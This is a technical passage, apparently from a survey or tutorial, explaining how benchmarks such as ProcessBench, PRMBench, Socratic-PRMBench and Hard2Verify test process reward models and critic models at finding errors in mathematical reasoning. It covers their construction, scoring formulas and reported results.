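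Generative judges are better when someone has to act on the result. It takes seconds to check a comment that 481 = 13 × 37, whereas a score of 42 comes with no explanation. Liu and colleagues also report that generative reward models usually outperform discriminative ones with the same base model, especially when choosing among answers. TRACE shows which sentences and transitions lowered a score, but this explanation covers only the argument's form.

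Liu and colleagues report that a generative judge's skill is closely related to its ability to solve problems itself, particularly in mathematics and coding. Such a judge is therefore likely to be least reliable on the problems where a user most needs help. A useful check before relying on one is to have it solve a sample of the problems without seeing the chains. A discriminative PRM also depends on its base model, and on how closely the new chains resemble its training data. TRACE doesn't need to solve the problems, but for the same reason it can't detect a wrong calculation.

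When there are many chains to check, Liu and colleagues suggest using a cheap model to check everything and a more expensive one to check selected cases. This works only if the cheap model doesn't pass too many errors. If a system forwarded only steps that scored below 50, the false claim that 481 is prime would never have reached the second judge, because the PRM trained on raw sampled labels scored it at least 50.

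## Testing whether a judge finds the first error: ProcessBench

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, experts marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. The Qwen team at Alibaba released the benchmark in December 2024, and researchers still use it to compare process reward models (PRMs) and critic models.

### The task

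A judge reads a problem and a solution whose steps are numbered from 0. It must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

One problem asks for the integer n, from 0 to 180, for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model, includes these steps (shortened here):

- Step 0: The cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
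- Step 2: The cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: The cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The correct label is 2. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given the right answer, 360 − 208 = 152. Step 3 is a valid deduction that points to 28 only because step 2 is wrong. A judge that returned 3 would get no credit, even though it had noticed that the solution was flawed. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, tested the formula in step 2 on an angle of 30°, found that cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs, and returned 2.

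Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four examples of what makes a step wrong:

- mathematical errors, such as a miscalculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the model misunderstands the problem or an idea it uses
- completeness errors, where the solution lacks a condition or justification that it needs to be valid

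Annotators could also reject a step for other reasons, and they did not record the type of error, so ProcessBench can't show which kinds of error a judge tends to miss. Completeness errors are probably the easiest to dispute, because mathematicians differ on how much a solution can leave out.

Stopping at the first error avoids disputes over later steps, such as step 3, and makes it easy to give PRMs and critic models the same test. A critic model outputs the number of the first step it judges wrong, and for a PRM, a program finds the first step that the PRM rejects.

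### Choosing and labelling the solutions

The problems come from the public test sets of four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues did not use four of the weaker models for the two olympiad sets. They then divided the solutions into more even steps, as described earlier, and selected equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers.

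The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination before they started. Even so, they hesitated over olympiad problems when unsure how to solve them, which made their work slower and less reliable. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions, but told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step.

Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution on which no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30%. They also discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error that the experts could find.

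| Subset | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | First three experts agreed, flawed | First three experts agreed, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agreed less often on flawed solutions partly because they had to choose the same step, whereas on a sound solution they only had to find nothing wrong. Their agreement across all the solutions they read was lower than these percentages, which cover only the solutions kept in the benchmark. Nearly all the others were discarded for lack of agreement, and the first three experts can't have been unanimous on any of those.

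### Flawed steps behind correct answers

Half of the selected solutions had correct final answers, so Zheng and colleagues could measure how often a solution with a correct answer contains a faulty step. The experts found at least one error in 7 of 200 such solutions on GSM8K (3.5%), 94 of 500 on MATH (18.8%), 161 of 500 on OlympiadBench (32.2%) and 259 of 500 on Omni-MATH (51.8%). The rate rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions, and no model was notably worse than the others.

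These rates apply only to solutions with correct answers. The share of flawed solutions in the whole benchmark, 65%, depends on how many wrong answers Zheng and colleagues chose to include, so it doesn't measure how often models produce flawed solutions. The true rates could be higher, because experts disagreed more about flawed solutions than sound ones, and the discarded solutions were therefore probably flawed more often.

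The rates also come from models from 2024 and depend on the subject and on what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in only 16% of the physics solutions with correct answers, although the problems were very hard.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the high rates on olympiad problems show a limitation of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, since it would reward many flawed solutions. The high rates also help explain why, as described earlier, labels from sampled continuations so often mark flawed steps as correct.

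The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench tests a judge's reading of the steps more than the GSM8K part does. On GSM8K, 200 of the 207 flawed solutions have a wrong final answer, so a judge that solved the problem itself and compared answers could almost always tell whether a solution contained an error. On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions have the right final answer, so the judge can find their errors only by checking the steps.

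### The F1 score

ProcessBench combines a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the exact step, with its accuracy on sound ones:

F1 = 2 × flawed accuracy × sound accuracy / (flawed accuracy + sound accuracy)

A judge with 60% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 60 × 90 / 150 = 72. A judge that approves everything has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so its F1 is 0, though the ordinary average of the two is 50. A judge that finds fault with every solution also gets 0. Zheng and colleagues calculate F1 for each subset and average the four results, so a GSM8K solution has 2.5 times as much weight as one from another subset.

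F1 usually combines precision and recall, unlike the F1 in ProcessBench. Some later papers use the usual version on ProcessBench data, so it helps to check the definition before comparing scores.

A single F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge tends to make. A judge with 60% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 72, and so does a judge with those accuracies reversed, but the second is four times as likely to reject a sound solution. This difference matters most when flawed chains are rare. If 100 of 1,000 chains were flawed, the first judge would find the first error in 60 of them and wrongly reject 90 of the 900 sound ones. Even if it also flagged the wrong step in the other 40 flawed chains, 47% of the chains it flagged would be sound. The second judge would wrongly reject 360 sound chains.

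### Turning PRM scores into verdicts

Some PRMs give each step a score rather than a right/wrong verdict, so they need a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of the pen chain, numbered from 0, the scores 0.95, 0.70, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, it returns 2, the false subtraction. With a threshold of 0.75, it returns 1, the remark about plastic, and with 0.3 it returns −1.

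For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four subsets. This slightly inflates the PRMs' GSM8K scores, since they were measured on the same solutions used to choose the threshold.

To check how much the choice of threshold mattered, ProcessBench also reports results with the best threshold for each subset. This raised the larger Skywork model's F1 from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH, so a poorly chosen threshold explains little of its weakness on those subsets.

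*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also uses GSM8K to select the threshold, as well as the method of scoring a step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for its own model. A fixed threshold is a stricter test because it requires no labels from the benchmark.

### Results in 2024

The first results, now mainly of historical interest, showed a wide gap between the PRMs of the time and the best reasoning model.

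| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

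Zheng and colleagues trained the third PRM themselves on the human labels of PRM800K, and they attribute its lead over the other PRMs to those labels. The comparison with Math-Shepherd is weak evidence for this because the two PRMs have different base models. Skywork-PRM-7B is a better comparison because it also comes from the Qwen2.5-Math family. It scored slightly higher than the third PRM on GSM8K but less than half as high on the two olympiad sets.

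Most judges were worse at locating errors than at recognising sound solutions. On Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd accepted 73.0% of the sound solutions but located only 14.2% of the errors, and even o1-mini did better on sound solutions (91.7%) than on errors (74.8%). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports that detecting errors is generally the harder task.

Some small models failed in opposite ways on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted only 6.2% of the sound solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted all of them but located only 15.5% of the errors.

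The ranking of the critic models depends heavily on how they were run. Zheng and colleagues had each open-weight model judge every solution eight times and took the most common verdict, while GPT-4o and o1-mini judged each solution once. When QwQ-32B-Preview also judged once, always choosing its most probable next token, its average F1 fell from 71.5 to 49.1, below GPT-4o's 61.9. Always choosing the most probable token may suit a reasoning model badly, but the size of the drop shows that QwQ-32B-Preview's apparent lead over GPT-4o relied on the vote.

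### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges have narrowed the gap, mainly at the lower end. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs and current language models on ProcessBench while building a benchmark for other subjects. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reported results for its own PRM and several rivals. The table shows average F1 from both papers.

| Judge | Type | Average F1 |
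|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash, thinking on | critic | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | critic | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5, thinking on | critic | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | PRM | 74.3 |

The best PRMs have improved by about 20 points since 2024. GPRM shows the judge the later steps of the solution and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In an analysis by GPRM's developers, a judge without the later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% with them. They explain that a detour can look like a mistake until a later step uses it. Critic models already have this advantage, since they normally read the whole solution before answering.

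Extended thinking helps critic models too, mostly the weaker ones. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 54.1 to 73.6, GPT-5.5's from 72.7 to 80.1, and Gemini-3.8-flash's only from 83.4 to 84.4.

None of these scores exceeds the 87.9 that o1-mini achieved in 2024, although many other models may have been tested elsewhere. These results come from different papers, so they don't establish that o1-mini is a better judge than GPT-5.5. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 in both Zheng and colleagues' tests and Sun and colleagues', as expected when a program simply reads off the model's verdicts. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, used as a critic, scored 58.0 in 2024 with eight votes, 55.1 with a single verdict, and 52.6 in the newer study, which averaged three runs. A gap of a few points between critic models in different papers may therefore come from the prompt or the number of votes.

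### Whether it still separates strong judges

ProcessBench still distinguishes weak judges from strong ones, but it has become less useful for ranking the strongest. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe its results as saturated. They gave each judge eight votes and measured the share of solutions it labelled correctly by three standards: identifying the exact step of the first error, coming within one step of it, and detecting whether the solution contained an error at all.

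| Judge | Exact step | Within one step | Error or no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.7% | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 84.4% | 89.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| OPV-32B | 80.9% | 88.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.7% | 83.9% | 91.2% |

The top three judges score within 1.5 points of one another on finding the exact step of the first error. With 3,400 solutions, each score has a margin of sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the order of the three means little.

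The columns also break down the remaining mistakes. Gpt-oss-120b did not give the right label for 15.3% of the solutions. It placed the first error one step off in 5.7% of solutions and further off in 5.8%. In the other 3.8%, it was wrong about whether an error existed. Three-quarters of its failures were therefore about where the solution first went wrong, which is also what the experts disagreed about most.

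The experts' disagreements give a rough idea of how much judges can still improve. If each expert were scored against the final label, one would be wrong when three of four agreed, and two would be wrong when three of five agreed. Based on the published agreement rates, a typical expert would be about 83% accurate on flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 94% on sound ones, with an average F1 of about 91 across all four subsets. This figure is on the high side because each expert's own vote helped decide the label, the experts had reference solutions, and the most disputed cases had been removed.

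By that estimate, a judge that scores in the high 80s already performs close to the level of a single expert. A higher score could mean that the judge finds more errors, or that it has learned to make the same choices as these annotators in borderline cases. Later audits have examined the separate question of whether the labels are correct.

### Old generators and missing cases

The judges may also do well because the errors are fairly easy to find. None of the twelve generators produces the long, exploratory chains typical of current reasoning models, and the average solution in every subset has fewer than nine steps. Wu and colleagues argue that newer models make subtler mistakes, and note that ProcessBench contains no proofs, only problems with a checkable final answer. In their own collection of solutions from stronger models, gpt-oss-120b labeled only 57.9% correctly. Tests on advanced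 proofs are also harder. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the best judge scored 65.1 on a measure that also requires a correct explanation.

Discarding solutions also makes ProcessBench easier. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly challenging problems, and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, especially at olympiad level. A judge will probably be less accurate on difficult, debatable solutions than its ProcessBench score suggests.

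ProcessBench also doesn't test a judge's verdicts after the first error, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to test step scores in general. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats every step after the first error as wrong when comparing a PRM's scores for correct and incorrect steps, and acknowledges that this may not match how reasoning really works. This rule would count the valid step 3 in the cosine example as an error. A judge that stops after finding the first error can get a perfect score on ProcessBench but be of little help to someone who has to repair a solution with several errors.

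### Contamination and other subjects

All the problems come from public test sets, and the solutions and labels have been public since December 2024. A newer judge may have been trained on any of them. Zheng and colleagues removed the problems that overlapped with ProcessBench before training their own PRM, but users can't assume other developers did the same.

Knowing the final answers seems to matter little for strong judges. When Wu and colleagues supplied the reference answers, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the exact step went from 84.7% to 83.3%, and Qwen3-Max-Preview's from 84.4% to 83.2%. These models could probably solve most of the problems already. It would be more serious if a judge had memorised the step labels, which this experiment doesn't test. The simplest safeguard is to label a small set of new solutions and check whether the judge does about as well on them.

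A judge that will be used outside mathematics must be tested on new solutions from outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues applied the ProcessBench task to 3,595 solutions in science and logic. Gemini-3.8-flash's score fell from 84.4 on ProcessBench to an average of 64.4 on these solutions, GPT-5.5's from 80.1 to 58.9, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's from 78.3 to 37.4. The PRM was 1.8 points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics but 21.5 points behind in the other subjects.

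The two also made opposite mistakes there. With its thinking switched off, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and failed to flag the error in 18.1%. For the PRM, the figures were 16.6% and 56.7%. GPT-5.5 would therefore suit someone who wants to miss fewer errors and has time to check extra alarms.

Liu and colleagues caution that a reward model's accuracy in detecting errors may not match its performance when it is used to select answers or train another model. A high score on ProcessBench may therefore not carry over to these uses, even within mathematics.

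## Testing which kinds of error a judge misses: PRMBench

PRMBench, unlike ProcessBench, sorts errors into categories and scores a judge on each category. It was released in January 2025 and contains 6,216 solutions to competition mathematics problems, with labels for 83,456 steps. Its developers inserted the errors, so they knew which type each was meant to be.

### How the developers made the cases

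To build PRMBench, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to contain a particular type of error. They then removed rewrites that had the wrong format or made unreasonable changes.

The average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are flawed, and the first flawed step is around the eighth. Five or six steps usually follow it, but PRMBench labels only about one of these as flawed, so it doesn't count every step after an error as wrong. In many cases, the rewritten solution probably returns to the original argument.

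Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of the cases. They judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, and over 98% different from the original. If the sample was typical, up to 8% of the benchmark, or nearly 500 cases, may contain an alteration that isn't a proper error of its type. ProcessBench was stricter, requiring three experts to agree on each label.

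### Nine categories

Each category is named after the quality a judge needs to handle it. The examples below are invented and use the pen problem (96 pens, 15 broken, the rest sold at 2 each).

| Group | Category | What the solution contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | a step that the solution doesn't need | "96 is also 100 − 4." |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | a loop back to an earlier step | "81 are left. Adding 15 gives 96 again, and 96 − 15 = 81." |
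| Soundness | Empirical soundness | a claim that contradicts established facts | "96 − 15 = 71." |
| Soundness | Step consistency | a conflict with another step | "81 are left", then "the 90 remaining pens" |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | a rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | "Take 15% off 96, as for a discount." |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | a false claim made with great certainty | "Without any doubt, 71 are left." |
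| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | a missing condition | "The shop can sell all 96 pens." |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | a subtle change that still looks right | "At least 15 pens are broken, so 81 are left." |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | a correct solution by another method | "96 × 2 = 192, less 30 for the broken pens, is 162." |

The categories overlap. Song and colleagues define domain inconsistency and overconfident claims as special types of factual error, and circular logic as a special type of redundancy. A small difference between a judge's scores on two related categories may therefore mean little.

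The multi-solution cases contain no errors and test whether a judge accepts an unfamiliar but correct method. QwQ-32B-Preview generated the solutions. There are only 165 of these cases, while every other category has at least 750.

### PRMScore and its chance level

PRMScore, the benchmark's main measure, combines two ordinary F1 scores, one for sound steps and one for flawed steps. ProcessBench defines F1 differently. For sound steps, precision is the share of approved steps that are sound, and recall is the share of sound steps that the judge approves. The score for flawed steps is calculated the same way, using the steps that the judge rejects.

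F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

PRMScore = w₁ × F1 on flawed steps + w₂ × F1 on sound steps

Song and colleagues say only that they designed the weights to separate models as much as possible, but their published results match weights of one half each. For example, GPT-4o has F1 scores of 46.7 on flawed steps and 86.9 on sound ones, and its PRMScore is the average of the two, 66.8. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that uses the same measure, gives both weights as one half.

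A judge can get a fairly high PRMScore, about 46, by approving every step without reading it. In an average case, 11.3 of the 13.4 steps are sound, so the judge's precision on sound steps is 0.843 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.915. Its F1 on flawed steps is 0 because it catches none of them. PRMScore is the average of the two F1s, scaled to 100. The table compares approving every step with other ways of judging blindly.

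| Strategy | F1 on sound steps | F1 on flawed steps | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every step | 0 | 27 | 14 |
| Flip a coin for each step | 63 | 24 | 43 |
| Approve every step | 91 | 0 | 46 |
| Reject a random 16% of steps | 84 | 16 | 50 |

Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing, and list the random judge as right on half of the sound steps and half of the flawed ones. By their formula, such a judge would score only about 43. Fifty is still a useful baseline because it is the highest expected score from rejecting steps at random. A judge reaches it by randomly rejecting about 16% of steps, which is the share that are flawed.

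Math-Shepherd's PRMScore of 47.0 is one point above that of a judge that approves everything, and below the baseline of 50. However, it does distinguish sound steps from flawed ones to some extent, since it rejected 61.1% of flawed steps and 48.5% of sound ones. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, another PRM, rejected only 13.0% of flawed steps and 5.0% of sound ones, yet scored 54.2. So PRMScore depends on how often a judge rejects steps as well as on how well it tells sound steps from flawed ones. A PRM with a badly chosen threshold can score below 50 even if its step scores contain useful information.

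### Results in 2025

The table shows some of the results that Song and colleagues report.

| Judge | Sound steps approved | Flawed steps caught | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 68.8 |
| o1-mini (394 cases) | 86.9% | 55.4% | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8% | 38.7% | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (394 cases) | 83.1% | 60.5% | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |
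| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 51.5% | 61.1% | 47.0 |

People scored 83.8, 15 points above the best models. The human score comes from three volunteers who judged 450 cases between them. Each covered three of the nine categories, so only one person judged each case and the study couldn't measure how well people agreed.

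The order of the top five models is unreliable. Song and colleagues ran o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 cases to save money. A sample of that size contains about 830 flawed steps, so o1-mini's 55.4% has a margin of sampling error of at least 3 points. Its perfect score in the multi-solution category is based on about ten solutions. Scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 66.8 with two worked examples in the prompt, as in the table, but 68.1 with none. Gemini-2.0-thinking scored 68.8 with the examples and 67.8 without them.

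Most of these judges approve steps too readily. ReasonEval-7B was right on 95.5% of the sound steps but only 21.2% of the flawed ones. The language models prompted as critics were more balanced but still missed 40% to 50% of the flawed steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces a training method, PRISM, to reduce this bias. PRISM made a PRM approve far fewer flawed steps and reject slightly more sound ones, but raised PRMScore only modestly. For anyone concerned about missed errors, the share of flawed steps caught is therefore a useful measure alongside PRMScore.

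Song and colleagues report conflicting scores for one PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B. Their main results give it 36.2, well below chance, while their detailed results give it 65.1, close to GPT-4o. The model approved only 30.1% of the sound steps in the lower-scoring results, but 88.5% in the higher-scoring ones. The most likely explanation is a change in the threshold or in how the program read the model's scores. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GPRM, also list 65.1, so that is probably the better figure to use.

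### Which errors judges miss

The next table breaks PRMScore down by category. The soundness column is the average of the four soundness categories.

| Judge | Redundancy | Circular logic | Soundness | Missing conditions | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 65.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 50.1 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
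| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 57.5 | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 44.0 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |

Most PRMs scored close to chance on simplicity. The PRMs in the main results averaged between 46.7 and 55.5 on this group, excluding the two Skywork models, whose scores are in doubt. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B caught only 1.2% of the redundant steps, so its score of 46.4 is almost exactly what it would have got by approving every step.

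Sensitivity looks easier than it is because PRMBench averages its three categories, and one of them, multi-solution cases, contains no errors. A judge that approves every step gets full marks in that category, and GPT-4o scored 99.2. Its sensitivity average is 75.8, higher than its 70.9 for soundness, but falls to 64.1 without the multi-solution cases. Missing conditions were the hardest category for Gemini-2.0-thinking and one of the hardest for GPT-4o. This weakness matters in practice because users may also overlook a missing condition.

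Song and colleagues also found that the later an error appeared in a solution, the better PRMs were at detecting it, while critic models performed about equally well wherever the error appeared.

### Newer scores

Two GPRM models now score higher than any judge in the original tests. The table compares results on PRMBench with average F1 on ProcessBench, which uses natural errors. The two benchmarks use different formulas, so the order within each column is more informative than the gap between columns.

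| Judge | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| GPRM-4B | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 31.5 |

GPRM's training may give it an advantage on PRMBench. Its developers first trained it on correct solutions to which they had added chosen types of error, much as Song and colleagues did. They then trained it on difficult examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes PRMs trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because of this overlap.

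The overlap with PRM800K seems to explain little of GPRM's lead. GPRM-4B scored 72.9 after the first stage, and the second stage added only one point. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, another PRM trained on PRM800K, scored 52.0. Training on inserted errors is a more plausible explanation. GPRM-4B and GenPRM-7B have the same score on ProcessBench, but GPRM-4B is 6.5 points ahead on PRMBench. Much of that lead comes from redundancy, where GPRM-4B scored 68.2 and GenPRM-7B scored 53.0. On soundness, the gap is 4.4 points.

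Results for current frontier models are easier to find on the medical version, *MedPRMBench*, where Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 63.6. A specialised medical PRM, Med-PRM-Reward, caught 83.8% of the flawed steps but scored only 56.1 because it also rejected many sound ones. This is the opposite of the approval bias in mathematics, and PRMScore penalises both.

### Whether inserted errors resemble natural ones

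The errors that GPT-4o inserts can look unlike the mistakes that models make on their own. In one published case, the problem is to find the product of four terms, from 1 + cos(π/8) to 1 + cos(7π/8). The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). The inserted error is to then apply the formula for adding two sines, although the problem requires multiplying them. The solution next includes the remark that this "doesn't help us compute the original product of sines" and ends with the comment that "the mistake didn't change the value" of the result. A judge could find such an error from these comments without checking any trigonometry.

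Results outside mathematics give a stronger reason to doubt that inserted errors show how well a judge finds the errors models make. Song and colleagues used the same method to make 5,504 cases in physics, chemistry and biology. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored between 71.1 and 73.7 on these, slightly above its 68.2 in mathematics. But when Sun and colleagues tested the same PRM on errors that models had made in science and logic problems, its F1 was less than half its ProcessBench score. The two tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the comparison isn't exact, but a user who relied on the inserted errors alone would have expected this PRM to work well in science.

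The main argument for inserting errors is that it controls how many of each type the benchmark contains. A collection of natural mistakes might include hundreds of miscalculations and very few rules borrowed from the wrong domain, while PRMBench has about 750 cases of each type. Inserting errors also avoids having to classify natural ones afterwards, which experts might do inconsistently. Judges also rank in a broadly similar order on the two benchmarks, with Skywork-PRM-7B the clearest exception in the table.

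PRMBench is therefore most useful for comparing a judge's performance across types of error. If a judge scores poorly on one type, testing it on a small set of natural errors of that type can show whether the weakness matters in practice. High scores need the same check, especially for a judge trained on inserted errors.

### Whether redundancy should count as an error

PRMBench counts it as a mistake when a judge approves a step that is true but redundant, even though a judge that checks only validity should approve it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught 50.6% of the flawed steps in the empirical soundness category and only 5.4% of the redundant ones. The low figure for redundancy may be reasonable for a PRM whose task is to find wrong steps. Since redundancy and circular logic make up almost a quarter of the cases, they noticeably lower the model's overall score.

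The labels in the trigonometry case show the same confusion. They mark every step from 8 to 15 as flawed. But step 9 only states the formula for adding two sines, which is true, and the calculation doesn't become false until step 12, which gives a wrong value for sin(π/4) × cos(π/8). Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking approved steps 9, 12 and 13. The benchmark treats all three approvals as equally wrong, although only steps 12 and 13 are false.

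Song and colleagues' procedure allows for this difference by giving each step a validity score and a redundancy score. This suits ReasonEval, but most PRMs give only one score per step. Song and colleagues suggest reducing the share of neutral labels in PRM training data, because those labels often mark redundant steps in PRM800K. A PRM might then learn to reject redundant steps, but its low scores would be harder to interpret.

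Redundancy is worth testing for, partly because long chains are expensive to generate. But a user who wants to find false steps should compare judges on the soundness and sensitivity categories and ignore the overall PRMScore. Someone who wants shorter chains should look at the simplicity scores. A high PRMScore also doesn't guarantee success in best-of-N selection, since Song and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two.

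### Sorting errors by reasoning pattern: Socratic-PRMBench

PRMBench classifies an error by what is wrong with it. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also considers the kind of reasoning the model was doing when it made the error. The benchmark was released in May 2025 and contains 2,995 flawed solutions, with 20 types of error in six reasoning patterns. For example, a plan for solving a differential equation might omit the step of finding the value of the constant. Every later calculation could follow the plan and still lead to an incomplete answer. In a case like this, a PRM flagged a later deduction but missed the fault in the plan.

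To make the cases, Li and colleagues trained a model to write solutions with each step labeled by its reasoning pattern. They ran it on problems from sources including GSM8K, Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench, and kept solutions that had the right answer and passed GPT-4o's check of every step. GPT-4o then inserted the errors, and Gemini-2.5-Pro filtered out cases that were implausible or had the wrong type of error.

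On a 10% sample, Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with human volunteers 93.3% of the time. This is weak evidence that it can recognise bad cases, because it accepted 92.7% of all the cases it checked. A filter that accepted every case might have agreed with the volunteers about as often.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest overall score of the PRMs, at 68.0. The table shows ReasonEval-7B's scores, averaged over the error types in each pattern.

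| Pattern | What the step does | Average position of first error | ReasonEval-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | restates the problem | 1.5 | 50.9 |
| Decomposition | divides it into parts or makes a plan | 3.0 | 54.4 |
| Regather | collects relevant facts and principles | 3.1 | 53.9 |
| Deduction | draws a conclusion from a premise | 5.4 | 64.0 |
| Verification | checks and corrects earlier work | 6.9 | 63.0 |
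| Integration | combines earlier conclusions | 7.2 | 73.2 |

ReasonEval-7B seems much worse at judging how a solution begins than how it ends, but the error patterns occur at different positions, and its scores rise almost steadily the later the first error appears. Song and colleagues also found that PRMs detect later errors better, so position may explain part or even most of the difference. Separating the effect of position from that of error type would require testing the same kind of error at several positions.

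Judges, including critic models, were weak at detecting redundancy here too. On steps that collect information, o3-mini scored 77.3 for imprecise facts and 71.3 for missing ones, but only 53.0 for redundant ones.

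## Testing judges on frontier-level proofs and long traces

Models now solve most of the problems in the older sets, so a test for current judges must differ from ProcessBench and PRMBench. The problems must be recent, or the judge may have been trained on their solutions. The answers should be proofs, which a judge cannot check by comparing a final number with its own. Strong models should write the solutions, since their mistakes are usually harder to find. Some tests also need long traces in which the model revises its earlier reasoning, as reasoning models often do before they write up an answer.

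### Hard2Verify

Hard2Verify, which Salesforce researchers released in October 2025, meets all of these requirements except the last. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems made public between July 2024 and July 2025 from ten contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code, dividing it into steps as they wrote. After Pandit and colleagues removed broken outputs and solutions with only a few dense steps, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. About 79% of the solutions answer open-ended problems.

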